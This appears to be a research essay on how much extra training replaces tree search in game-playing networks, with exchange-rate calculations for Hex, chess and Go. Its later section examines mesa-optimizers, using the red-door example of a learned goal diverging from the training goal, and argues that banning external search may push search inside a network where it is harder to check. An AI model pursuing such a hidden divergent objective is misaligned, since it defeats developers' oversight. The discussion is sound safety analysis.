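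Monroe and colleagues also measured how much a better network helps when both players search. Without search, Leela-CF was 278 Elo points stronger than an older convolutional network. When both searched for the same time, its lead was between 105 and 112 points. Draws, which made up about half the games, account for part of this drop. In the fastest of the three matches, Leela-CF won 846 games and lost 223, which would correspond to a lead of about 230 points if draws were excluded. Most of the strength that training adds to the raw network therefore seems to remain when search is added.

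Other recent reports of strong raw play are harder to use. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) calls BT4's policy grandmaster-level and mentions that it beat a player rated above 2,100 by five games to none. The match is weak evidence of that strength, since a player rated only 200 points above the opponent would win all five games about a quarter of the time if there were no draws.

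*CHSM8* (2026) gives a small example of training replacing search. It compares three chess transformers with ChessLFM, a weaker network that can also search. Search raised ChessLFM's rating from 1,687 to 2,001 but took about thirty times as long per move. One of the three transformers, playing without search, was about even with the searching ChessLFM, and the other two were 50 to 70 points ahead. The better networks made up for the lack of search, but without matching figures for training compute, the result doesn't show how much training it takes to replace search.

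We found no comparable ratings of raw Go networks from 2025 or 2026, so the best evidence for Go is still the comparison of the two KataGo networks.

### Braun's small student

Braun used distillation, training a much smaller chess network (the student) to imitate the main one (the teacher). The final student has 470,000 parameters, 13.4 times fewer than the teacher, and learned from 20 million stored self-play positions labelled with search results. Its rating was 2,697 with 10,000 nodes per move (417 points below the teacher) and 2,873 with 100,000 (378 points below). Braun rated this student only with search, so the result doesn't show how strong a distilled network can be without it.

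An earlier student, almost the same size as the later one, was 13.2 times smaller than its teacher and 291 points weaker when both searched 64 nodes. It drew level when it searched 850 nodes, 13.3 times as many as the teacher. With about the same amount of arithmetic, a small network with a large search therefore played as well as a large network with a small search. However, the student could not search that many nodes in the same time as the teacher. When Braun allowed for its actual speed, it searched 186 nodes and was 166 points weaker.

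Another student, with 1.33 million parameters, imitated only its teacher's raw outputs. It trailed its teacher by 176 points when both searched 25 nodes and by 258 when both searched 250, whereas the additive formula that Villalobos and Atkinson fitted to Hex predicts a constant gap. Braun warns that this teacher had trouble finishing won games, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to other networks.

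### Counting the search behind the labels

Training compute includes the searches used to produce the labels, and leaving them out understates how much training it takes to replace search during play. Braun's final student needed labels for 20 million positions, which took about 10 billion evaluations by the larger networks at Braun's assumed average of 500 per position. Its own training, 23 passes over the data, used about as much arithmetic as 100 million of those evaluations. The labels therefore took roughly a hundred times as much compute as the training, and the full self-play run behind them took ten times as much as the labels. Monroe and colleagues avoided this computation by reusing old games, but the searches in those games still count towards Leela-CF's training compute. The labels in ChessBench took much less compute because Stockfish needs little arithmetic to evaluate a position.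 At 10¹¹ operations per second, about the peak for one processor core, its 8,864 days of computation come to 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations. That adds under 2% to the training compute of the largest transformer, but more than 40% to that of the smallest.

### A rough exchange rate for chess

Estimating a rough exchange rate requires $a$ from networks that differ mainly in training compute and $b$ from a search by a similar network. In the DeepMind tournament, Leela gained 566 points by searching 400 nodes, which gives a $b$ of 218 points per tenfold increase in nodes. Four pairs of networks could be used to estimate $a$. In each pair the larger network has more parameters, and the calculation assumes that both trained on the same number of examples, so that training compute is proportional to the operations per evaluation. The calculation excludes the compute used to produce the training labels.

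| Networks compared | Growth in training compute | Elo gained | Elo per tenfold increase | Exchange rate | Training needed to replace 400 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 9 to 270 million, ratings by Ruoss and colleagues | 30× | 274 | 186 | 7 | 1,100× |
| The same two networks, ratings in *CHSM8* | 30× | 102 | 69 | 2 | over 100 million× |
| Leela, BT3 to BT4, ratings by Lc0 | 1.8× | 91 | 346 | 39 | 43× |
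| Small test networks, ratings by Monroe and colleagues | 1.7× | 87 | 362 | 46 | 37× |

At Jones's rate for Hex, replacing a 400-node search would take about 160 times as much training. That is within the range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any figure.

The measured gain from training depends heavily on the opponents. In the first two rows, which compare the same two networks, thirty times the compute adds 274 points in a tournament of mixed players but only 102 in games against Stockfish. In the Stockfish games, the 136-million-parameter network was stronger than the one twice its size, rated 2,584 to the larger network's 2,505. The larger network did better in the original tournament, so more training did not make it worse in general. The estimate of over 100 million comes mainly from dividing a large search gain by a small and uncertain training gain.

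The last two rows have the opposite weakness. Each covers less than a doubling of compute, and extending it to a fortyfold increase assumes returns do not diminish. The DeepMind ratings suggest they do, because the last doubling of size added only 40 points. The small test networks had 2.5 and 4 million parameters, and at that size growth probably still improves play substantially. Given their margins of error, the gain per tenfold increase could be anywhere from about 250 to 470 points.

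In every row, the developers increased the size of the network but not the amount of data, which is unlikely to be the best use of extra compute. Increasing both would probably produce a larger gain per tenfold step, so replacing search would take less extra training. The figures for $a$ and $b$ also come from different kinds of players. The DeepMind transformers imitate Stockfish and compare all legal moves, while the search gain was measured on a Leela network that learned from self-play, starting from a single evaluation. On the evidence for chess, replacing a 400-node search probably takes between tens and thousands of times the training.

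A larger network also uses more compute on every move. At the exchange rate in the first row, a raw network that replaced a 400-node search would be about 1,100 times larger than the network used in that search, and its single evaluation would take nearly three times as many operations as the whole search. At the rate for BT3 and BT4, the raw network would be 43 times larger and its evaluation would take about a ninth as many operations as the search. Replacing search with a larger network may therefore not save any test-time compute. Training the same network on more data would avoid this problem, but none of these studies measured how much search that could replace.

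## Why training can stand in for search, and where it cannot

No theory yet predicts how much training replaces a given amount of search. Researchers have proved part of the explanation for how search improves on a network's own choice of move. The rest, including why training replaces search at the rate Jones measured in Hex, is conjecture with some experimental support.

### Copying a search into a network

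A few months before AlphaGo Zero appeared, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, showed that a network can learn to play about as well as a large search. They used 9×9 Hex, the board on which Jones later measured the exchange rate between training and search. Their search ran 10,000 simulations per move without a guiding network and judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. They recorded how the search divided its visits among the legal moves in 100,000 positions and trained a convolutional network to predict that division. Then they added three more batches of 100,000 positions, taken from the network's own play. The final network, playing without search, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from.

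The network reached this strength without memorising the search's moves. After the first batch, its top-ranked move still differed from the search's in nearly half the positions, yet it was only about 120 Elo weaker than the final version. Many of those disagreements were probably between moves of similar strength. Learning how the search divided its visits among all the moves made the network about 50 Elo stronger than learning only the chosen move, because the visits show when two moves are nearly equal. Copying can also fail. In an earlier experiment on Atari video games, a network trained on 800,000 moves from a tree search remained far weaker than the search.

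Anthony and colleagues then used the network to guide the search. The guided search won 97% of games against the unguided one, although running the network halved the search's speed. Doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search gave a score of only 56%. The network added about 600 Elo points, and the doubling added about 40. The stronger search can then label new positions to train the next network, as in AlphaZero.

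### What a search adds to the network's policy

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what AlphaZero's visit counts approximate. Suppose a position has $|A|$ legal moves and the search has made $N$ passes, $n_a$ of them through move $a$. Counting one extra visit per move to avoid dividing by zero, the share of visits that goes to move $a$ is

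$$\hat\pi_a = \frac{1+n_a}{|A|+N}$$

Grill and colleagues compared these shares with the solution of an optimisation problem:

$$\bar\pi = \arg\max_{y}\left[\sum_a q_a\,y_a - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(p, y)\right], \qquad \lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}$$

Here $y$ is any probability distribution over the moves, $q_a$ is the search's value estimate for move $a$, $p$ is the raw network's policy, and $c$ is the exploration constant. The KL divergence measures how far $y$ is from $p$. The best $y$ therefore favours moves with high estimated values, but the penalty limits how far it departs from $p$. The penalty shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the result of a longer search depends more on the estimated values and less on the network's policy.

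They proved that AlphaZero's selection rule always picks the move for which an extra visit would raise the bracketed expression fastest, and that this move's current share of visits is never above its share in the ideal solution $\bar\pi$. The visits therefore keep moving towards $\bar\pi$. If $\bar\pi$ stayed constant, no move's share of visits would differ from its share in $\bar\pi$ by more than $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$. The bound does not cover a real search, where $\bar\pi$ shifts as the value estimates change.

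The ideal solution improves on the raw network because keeping the network's policy, $y = p$, is always allowed and carries no penalty. The best $y$ must score at least as well after its penalty is subtracted, so its average value is at least as high as the network's. But these values are the search's own estimates, so *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) adds the condition that they be accurate enough. If they are wrong, training copies the search's mistakes.

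A position with two moves shows how copying shortens later searches. As in the earlier example, the network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, and the constant is 1.5. This time B is the better move, and the search values A at −0.10 and B at +0.10. After 16 passes, $\lambda_N$ is 1/3, and the ideal solution gives B a probability of only 33%. B becomes the more probable move after about 77 passes, and its probability reaches 86% after 1,600.

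Suppose instead that the program runs a 16-pass search, trains the network to reproduce the result exactly, and repeats. B's probability rises from 20% to 33%, then 48%, then 62%. After three searches totalling 48 passes, the raw network ranks B first without searching, whereas the original network needed a 77-pass search to do so. Real training moves the network only slightly towards each target, and value estimates change along the way, but the principle is the same.

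With few passes, the visits can be a poor approximation to $\bar\pi$. A search may need many more passes before a newly found strong move gathers visits, and a move it never tries cannot improve at all. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) notes that AlphaZero does not guarantee an improvement with few passes. A newer method, Gumbel AlphaZero, does. It draws a random set of candidate moves, weighted by the policy, and repeatedly discards the weaker ones. A proof of improvement is unusual for tree search, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The exchange rate near a single node therefore depends on the search method as well as the game. If a better method gained more from its first few nodes, replacing them would take more training.

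### One position against all positions

A search finds a good move for the current position, but what it finds does not carry over to other positions, as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out. A network can apply what it learns to other positions. Jones used this difference to make sense of his result, reasoning that computation at test time has to improve play in only one position, whereas training has to improve it across the whole distribution of positions that might arise.

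In Hex, ten times the training replaces roughly fifteen times the search, far more than this argument alone seems to predict. A 9×9 board has 81 cells, each empty or filled with one of two colours, which makes about 4 × 10³⁸ arrangements, although many of them can't occur in a game. If a network had to learn each position separately, ten times the training would barely help, because almost every position in a new game would still be unfamiliar.

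Positions must therefore have a lot in common. In Hex, for example, two stones of one colour that both touch the same two empty cells are effectively connected, because if the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other. A network that has learned this can use it anywhere on the board. Anthony and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation, since training on 400,000 positions was enough to match a 10,000-simulation search, even though the board has vastly more possible arrangements.

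Shared patterns also show which part of the puzzle Jones's argument solves. Suppose that a game contains $K$ patterns and that training divides its compute $C$ evenly among them. If strength rises with the logarithm of training per pattern and of search $T$, the rating is

$$r = a\log_{10}\frac{C}{K} + b\log_{10}T + k = a\log_{10}C + b\log_{10}T + (k - a\log_{10}K)$$

The number of patterns affects only the constant at the end. A game with more patterns takes more training to reach a given strength, but the exchange rate is still $10^{a/b}$. The need to cover a whole distribution can explain why training uses so much more compute in total than one search. Jones's limit for the 9×9 training runs was about a hundred million times what his largest network uses for one 64-node search. But that need does not explain why a tenfold increase in training is worth about as much as a tenfold increase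 in search.

Extra training and extra search are worth about the same only if training improves the network's judgement of each pattern about as quickly as searching more nodes improves its judgement of one position. This is plausible because most training compute goes into searches, but it is a conjecture. It also can't be a general law, because the rate at which training replaces search in the reanalysed Hex data changes with playing strength.

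### A toy model of compute and winning

Jones credits Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with making him aware of the toy game that his training results resemble, in which players draw random numbers in proportion to their compute and the highest number wins. If one player draws $m$ numbers and the other draws $n$, each of the $m+n$ numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability

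$$\frac{m}{m+n}$$

A player who draws twice as many random numbers as its opponent has a 2/3 chance of drawing the highest. Jones suggested that Hex might work in a similar way, with each program having a pool of strategies proportional to its compute and the better strategy winning. But he added that, on the evidence he had, he could only consider the resemblance a coincidence.

The model explains why results might depend on the ratio of two compute budgets rather than their difference, and therefore why Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. It also produces steady progress without sudden insights.

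The toy game does not explain how steep the line is. In Jones's fit for Hex, a player with twice the compute scores 71%, but a player in the toy game would need 2.4 times as many draws to match that score. The slope that Neumann and Gros found in Connect Four and Pentago corresponds to only about 1.5 times as many draws for twice the compute. In Hex, the number of draws would have to grow faster than compute, which suggests that strategies build on one another, unlike independent draws. The toy game also has no perfect play, because a higher number is always possible.

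The model also doesn't explain how training and search combine to set the number of draws. If the number of draws were the sum of the two budgets, search would make no visible difference, because training uses so much more compute. If it were their product, multiplying either budget by ten would add 400 Elo, and the exchange rate would be exactly 10. The product is much closer to what Jones measured, but the model gives no reason to multiply the budgets.

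### Positions that training seldom visits

Self-play produces some positions far more often than others. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* found that in Connect Four and Pentago the frequency of the $n$th most common position is proportional to $1/n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.8 and 1.0. This pattern, known from word counts in natural language, appears even in random play. It arises largely from how the game branches, since every game passes through the opening, while later positions split into ever more variations.

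If $\alpha$ is 1, the thousand most common of a billion different positions would account for 35% of those that arise in play, and the million most common for 68%. Each tenfold increase in the number of positions a raw network has learned would add 11 percentage points to this coverage. It would have to learn 900 million positions to gain the last 11 points. This could be one reason why strength rises with the logarithm of training, though the calculation ignores the patterns that positions share.

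In Connect Four, the networks' value errors rose steadily as positions became rarer. A conventional search program, however, solved rare positions much faster than common ones, because rare positions mostly come late in the game. Training and search therefore have partly opposite strengths. A program that is not allowed to search has to learn a huge number of uncommon positions that a short search could have handled as they came up.

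### What complexity theory rules out

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, so its results concern games generalised to boards of any width $n$. In 1981 Stefan Reisch proved that deciding who wins a Hex position is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows as a power of $n$. Most researchers believe that no method can solve all such problems in polynomial time (time that grows only as a power of $n$), but nobody has proved it. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved a stronger result for chess in the same year. They showed that generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time method can solve it.

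A fixed-size network that slides across boards of any width does work roughly proportional to the number of squares, so no amount of training can make it evaluate every position of generalised chess correctly. The same is true of Hex if, as is commonly believed, some problems in PSPACE can't be solved in polynomial time. Convolutional networks are also limited because each layer passes information only a short distance. On a wide enough Hex board, a network with a fixed number of layers can't even determine whether a chain of stones joins the two sides.

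These theorems limit modest searches as much as networks that play without search. A program that searches a million nodes per move on every board still runs in polynomial time, so it can't play generalised chess perfectly. The total work must grow faster than any power of the board's width, but the theorems don't require that work to happen during the game. It is an open question whether networks of polynomial size could play perfectly if the developer could spend exponential time on training and use a larger network for each larger board.

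The theorems impose no limit when the board's size is fixed. An 8×8 chessboard or a 9×9 Hex board has a finite number of positions, so a program could play perfectly without search by looking up the best move for each position in a table, and a large enough network could represent that table. The obstacles are the size of the table and the training needed to fill it. Complexity theory therefore can't settle whether training could replace a 64-node search on Jones's board.

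### Looking ahead inside one evaluation

A raw network has no search tree, but it may still use information about future moves to compute its output. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested this on Leela's T82 network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network has separate activations (internal numbers) for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can see where it stores information about a move.

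The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that T82 solved but a smaller Leela network did not. Each solution has at least three steps: the player's move, the opponent's reply, and the player's follow-up. To test whether T82 used information about the follow-up, the researchers ran it on each puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different best move. They then copied the activations of one square at one layer from the altered run into the original one. If T82 then gives the correct move a much lower probability, the replaced activations contained information it needed to choose that move.

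At layer 10, changing the square where the follow-up would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among 61 other squares averaged 0.55. Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the follow-up's square back to the first move's square. Setting a single number in it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A small classifier that read the activations identified the follow-up's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network's activations.

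Because they chose difficult puzzles that the network had solved, the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. They also traced only one line of moves, whereas a search compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also used puzzles, but examined moves further ahead and more than one line of play. He found traces of the player's moves up to seven moves into the solution, counting both sides, though the traces weakened with distance. In puzzles with two about equally good lines, disrupting the follow-up in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, which suggests that it compares alternatives.

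The network may instead have memorised tactical patterns several moves long. A stored pattern could leave the same traces as a calculation, but it would need many similar examples in training and would be less useful in unfamiliar positions. Cruz could not rule this out. He also found that the squares of the opponent's replies had no significant direct effect when they differed from the player's, which would be odd if the network calculated like a tree search. Jenner and colleagues had noticed the same and thought the replies in their puzzles might be obvious. Evidence from altered activations generally needs caution. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* used a related method to change the value predictions of DeepMind's 270-million-parameter chess transformer, but control tests weakened the case that the targeted chess concept was responsible.

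Even if the network does look ahead, it does not always play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that T82 would choose after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the correct move but the final output did not. The signs of look-ahead were somewhat weaker in these puzzles but still present. In 87% of them, the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When they shifted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 72% of the puzzles. Apparently, a learned preference for safe play had overridden the correct move.

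Training had not replaced search on these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on them, the correct move received the most visits in 99.4% of cases. Training on these positions would have taught the network the right answers, but they had most likely never come up in training. Comparing positions one move ahead would also have helped often, because in 97% of the puzzles the network's value output rated the position after the correct move above the one after the move it chose.

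A network trained for longer may play better without a search tree partly because it has learned to do some of the looking ahead within its layers. This is still conjecture, because these experiments studied finished networks and did not measure whether look-ahead grows with training. Internal look-ahead would also be limited in a way that tree search is not, because a single evaluation passes through a fixed number of layers. In T82, the traces of future moves had almost disappeared by the seventh move.

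## What the exchange rates predict about forbidding deliberation

The safety argument for limiting deliberation starts from a concern about what a trained network might be searching for. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer that searches through a network's parameters, and it might produce a network that is itself an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer. Developers choose the training objective, but they don't directly choose the objective that a mesa-optimizer pursues.

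The two objectives can agree in training and differ later. In one example, a program earns a reward for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and its behaviour in training would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, a program that looks for red things would still navigate well, but it would go to the red objects instead of the doors.

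Hubinger and colleagues suggest that penalizing computation time could make mesa-optimizers less likely, because training would then favour ready-made rules of thumb over working things out during use. A ban on deliberation, which they don't propose, is the extreme case of such a penalty. They call the idea a hypothesis and warn that a mesa-optimizer with little time may be unable to work out how its actions serve the training objective, so training may give it a simpler goal that usually has the same results. They compare this to people, who care about food and pain and don't calculate how each action affects the spread of their genes.

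### Why search is hard to give up

The same paper contains a toy model of why a limit on search could be expensive. Suppose an environment has $N$ different situations, each needing its own policy. Training supplies $P$ units of optimization, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. It takes $f(x)$ of these units to produce a network that can do $x$ units of its own optimization in each situation. The rest must be divided among all $N$ situations, so the total applied to each one is

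$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

An invented example shows how much extra training would make up for a ban. Let $P$ be 1,000 and $f(x)$ be $x^2$. With 10 situations, the best choice is $x = 5$, which gives 102.5 units per situation, compared with 100 for a network without search. A developer could make up for a ban with 2.5% more training. With 1,000 situations, the best choice is to use all the training to build the ability to search, which gives about 31.6 units per situation, compared with 1 without search. Making up for a ban would then take nearly 32 times the training.

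Real board games don't fit the model's assumption that each situation needs its own policy. If every arrangement on a 9×9 Hex board needed its own policy, no feasible amount of training would replace even a 64-node search, whereas Jones's rate implies that about 34 times the training would. Variety does make search more valuable, as the model predicts, but the model greatly overstates how much training is needed to replace search in a game whose positions resemble one another.

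Hubinger and colleagues named Go, chess and shogi as games where leaving all the optimization to training "does not scale". They thought a plain network would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play chess well. Chess networks have since become strong without external search, and some show signs of looking ahead internally. Less has changed in Go, which *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) still describes as a challenge solved only with model-based methods, which use a model of the game to look ahead.

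### External and internal search

A ban on external tree search is easy to state and check. The developer removes the search code and lets the raw network play. Preventing search inside the network is much harder, because there is no separate code to remove. A developer can limit the number of layers, and so the number of consecutive steps in one evaluation, but that also limits every other calculation the network might need.

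Banning external search could even encourage internal search. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a hard-coded tree search reduces the benefit of learning to search internally. If so, removing it makes internal search more useful, and the long extra training gives the network more opportunity to learn it. Nobody has measured this effect in board games. Leela's network shows signs of look-ahead, but it learned from games played with an external search, so we can't infer from those signs whether a ban would have this effect.

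The exchange rates apply only to a ban on external search during play. They assume the developer may still use search during training, and they don't measure how much optimization the resulting network does internally.

### Two prices for AlphaGo Zero's search

The forum thread *Is AlphaZero any good without the tree search* began with a question about how capable AI can be with and without tree search. In reply, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen cited AlphaGo Zero's ratings and suggested using Jones's results to calculate how much training would make up for removing the search. The two ways to do this calculation give very different answers.

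The calculation can start from the number of nodes searched. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in self-play. At the Hex rate, where ten times the training replaces fifteen times the search, the price of removing them is

$$F = 10^{\,\log 1600/\log 15} = 10^{\,3.20/1.18} \approx 530$$

The Elo gap gives another estimate of how much training would replace search. AlphaGo Zero was rated 2,130 points higher with search than without it. If ten times the training adds 500 points, as in Hex, closing the gap takes $10^{2130/500}$, or about 18,000 times the training. With the 220 points measured in Connect Four and Pentago, it takes $10^{2130/220}$, or nearly five billion times.

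The answers disagree because AlphaGo Zero gains more from search than the Hex figures imply. At about 425 Elo points for each tenfold increase in search, 1,600 nodes would add about 1,360 points. The measured gain is about 770 points larger.

Part of the difference probably comes from the node count. The ratings come from a tournament with five seconds per move, enough for perhaps 10,000 to 80,000 nodes. At the Hex rate, replacing a 10,000-node search takes about 2,500 times the training, and replacing an 80,000-node search takes about 15,000 times, which is close to the estimate from the Elo gap with a slope of 500.

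Search may also be worth more in Go than in Hex. Tian and colleagues found that doubling the search added about 200 points to ELF OpenGo. At that rate, the 10.6 doublings from one node to 1,600 would account for the entire 2,130 points. This match is partly coincidence, because their measurements began at 800 nodes and the first few nodes probably add less. If the tournament searches were much larger than 1,600 nodes, the average gain per doubling was smaller.

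The five billion figure combines a gap measured in Go with a training slope from much simpler games. In Neumann and Gros's experiment, the worst Connect Four network was less than 1,200 Elo points below perfect play, so no search could have added 2,130 points to it. Training slopes also depend on the method and on how far the players are from perfect play. The figure is a useful warning against mixing Elo figures from different games, but not a credible forecast for Go.

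AlphaGo Zero's training history suggests a much steeper slope. According to the World Economic Forum (2017), the program was rated above 4,000 after three days of training, and a larger version reached almost 5,200 after 40 days. If both runs used the same hardware, 13 times the compute added less than 1,200 points, or less than about 1,070 per tenfold increase. At that slope, closing the gap would take about 100 times the training. That estimate is probably too low, because programs tend to improve faster early in training, when the first rating was taken, and because the larger network may account for part of the gain.

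| Starting point | Assumption | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 nodes | Hex exchange rate, 15 | 530× |
| 1,600 nodes | Highest rate estimated from KataGo, 12 | 930× |
| 10,000 nodes | Hex exchange rate, 15 | 2,500× |
| 80,000 nodes | Hex exchange rate, 15 | 15,000× |
| 2,130 Elo points | 1,070 points per tenfold increase | 100× |
| 2,130 Elo points | 500 points per tenfold increase | 18,000× |
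| 2,130 Elo points | 220 points per tenfold increase | 4.8 billion× |

Replacing the search used in the tournament most plausibly seems to require thousands or low tens of thousands of times as much training. The node count is the better basis for the estimate when it is known, because it requires only an exchange rate, which doesn't depend on the Elo scale. The Elo gap is useful when the node count is uncertain, but the training slope should then come from the same game.

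Every row assumes that the trade holds over the whole range, which nobody has tested. In a table in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Villalobos and Atkinson put the limit of the trade for tree search at 1.6 orders of magnitude of either kind of compute, a factor of about 40. A fortyfold cut would leave AlphaGo Zero searching 40 nodes instead of 1,600. Removing the search entirely requires a trade over 3.2 orders of magnitude, twice that limit.

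### Brown's estimate of 100,000

By the best-known estimate, AlphaGo Zero would have needed about 100,000 times the training to play as well without search. The estimate comes from Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI who previously built poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University. Poker research groups had competed mainly by making their programs larger, and his team's program lost an 80,000-hand match against four professionals in 2015. Brown came to think that what the programs lacked was planning during play. In his 2026 lecture slides, *RL for LLMs*, he still compares AlphaGo Zero with and without search to show what test-time compute can do.

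His estimate fits a calculation from the Elo gap. A factor of 100,000 is five tenfold increases, so the gap of 2,130 points works out to 426 points per increase. That is close to the 400 points implied by Jones's rule that a player with twice the compute wins two thirds of its games. With exactly 400 points per increase, the factor would be about 210,000, which is 100,000 to the nearest order of magnitude. Brown probably reasoned this way, although other assumptions could lead to the same round number.

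Jones's fitted slope of 510 points would have given about 15,000 instead of 210,000. The slopes differ only modestly, but that difference alone changes the result by a factor of 14. Brown's figure is therefore a reasonable reading of the Elo gap, but it could be too high or too low by a factor of ten or more.

In the notes to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a podcast interview with Brown, the hosts give a smaller range, equating one unit of test-time compute with making a model 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. They don't define the unit, and model size isn't the same as training compute, because a larger model usually needs more data too. In Connect Four, the best network size grew as training compute to the power 0.62. If that applied here, a network 1,000 times larger would need about 70,000 times the training compute, which isn't far from Brown's figure.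 But the exponent comes from tiny networks, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

### The price depends on the target

A developer may not need all the strength that search provided. AlphaGo Zero's raw network was already almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, so matching that program would have taken little extra training. Beating Ke Jie, the highest-rated human player at the time, would have taken more, because the World Economic Forum article put him at about 3,700 Elo, 645 points above the raw network.

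| Target | Rating | Points to gain | Training at 500 points per tenfold | Training at 220 points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 89 | 1.5× | 2.5× |
| Ke Jie | about 3,700 | 645 | 20× | 850× |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 1,803 | 4,000× | 160 million× |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | 2,130 | 18,000× | 4.8 billion× |

At the Hex slope, a raw network could match the best human with about 20 times the training, roughly a thousandth of what it would need to match AlphaGo Zero with search. Ratings that link people to programs can be off by hundreds of points, and an error of 300 points would change the training needed fourfold. Even so, a ban on search that looks prohibitive to a developer competing for the strongest program may be workable for one who only needs top professional play.

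The calculation fails near a ceiling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a raw network's ceiling is −500 Elo, that the network is now at −900, and that each tenfold increase in training halves the remaining distance. Reaching −700 takes 10 times the training, −600 takes 100 times and −525 takes 10,000 times. No finite amount of training reaches −500 or higher. In Villalobos and Atkinson's fit, the ceiling for Hex networks without search is about −500 Elo, although its exact position is uncertain.

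Go programs are still far from perfect play, but a network of fixed size can stop improving before it gets there. Tian and colleagues took the large gain from doubling ELF OpenGo's search as evidence that the network's capacity was limiting its strength. If they were right, training the same network for thousands of times longer would have added little, and the developer would have needed a larger one. Better design can also reduce the extra training needed, as it did for Leela's raw networks.

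Regaining the old rating also doesn't restore everything that search provided. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search helps most in unfamiliar situations, because it lets a program adapt without more training. KataGo's raw network, for example, lost all 160 games of one test to an adversary that a modest search could mostly handle. A developer who trained the network until its ordinary rating recovered might still have to protect it separately against such opponents.

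### When the extra training pays for itself

The training takes place once, whereas the saving recurs at every move. Suppose that training a Hex program took 10¹⁶ operations, that its network needs 500,000 operations per evaluation, and that it searches 64 nodes per move. Replacing the search takes about 34 times the training, or 3.3 × 10¹⁷ additional operations. Each move then takes one evaluation instead of 64, which saves 63 × 500,000, or 3.15 × 10⁷ operations. The extra training pays for itself after

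$$\frac{3.3 \times 10^{17}}{3.15 \times 10^{7}} \approx 10^{10}\ \text{moves}$$

A program making one move per second would need more than 300 years to reach that number. A service playing against millions of people could reach it much sooner. The earlier estimate for the longest Hex runs was higher, at 67 billion moves, because it was based on about six times as much original training, and the break-even point rises in proportion to that training.

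The general formula, with $C$ for the original training compute and $c$ for the operations per evaluation, is

$$M = \frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{F-1}{S-1}$$

At the Hex rate, the second fraction changes slowly with the size of the search. It is 0.8 for two nodes, 0.53 for 64 and 0.39 for 512. The break-even point therefore depends mostly on $C/c$, the number of evaluations that the original training compute could have run. In this example $C/c$ is 20 billion, so a ban on search breaks even after roughly 16 billion moves if it replaces a two-node search and 8 billion if it replaces a 512-node search.

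With a worse exchange rate, it takes longer for the computation saved during play to make up for the extra training. If ten times the training replaced only five times the search, which is about the rate Villalobos and Atkinson found for strong Hex programs, removing 64 nodes would take 380 times the training, and the savings would make up for it after about 120 billion moves. Allowing a larger network has the opposite effect. If the new network may use four times as many operations per evaluation, the training required falls to about 11 times the original amount, and the savings make up for it after about 3 billion moves.

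### How to split a budget between training and search

Without a ban, a developer would rarely choose between 64 nodes and none. The cheapest plan usually combines some extra training with some search, and Epoch AI derived a rule for finding it. Suppose that increasing training by $\beta$ orders of magnitude allows test-time compute to fall by $\alpha$ orders of magnitude at equal performance. The cheapest plan then spends these shares of total compute:

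$$\text{training: } \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} \qquad\qquad \text{test time: } \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Test-time compute here means the total for all the moves the program will ever make. In the proof, raising training compute by a small fraction $\beta t$ adds $\beta t$ times the training compute and saves $\alpha t$ times the test-time compute. The developer should train more if this saves more compute than it adds, and less if it saves less. When total compute is lowest, the two amounts are equal, so $\beta$ times the training compute equals $\alpha$ times the test-time compute.

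If one order of magnitude more training replaces one order of magnitude of test-time compute, total compute for a given performance is lowest when the two budgets are equal. Epoch AI's illustration starts with 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for use. Multiplying training by ten and dividing use by ten cuts the total from 101 units to 20 without changing performance.

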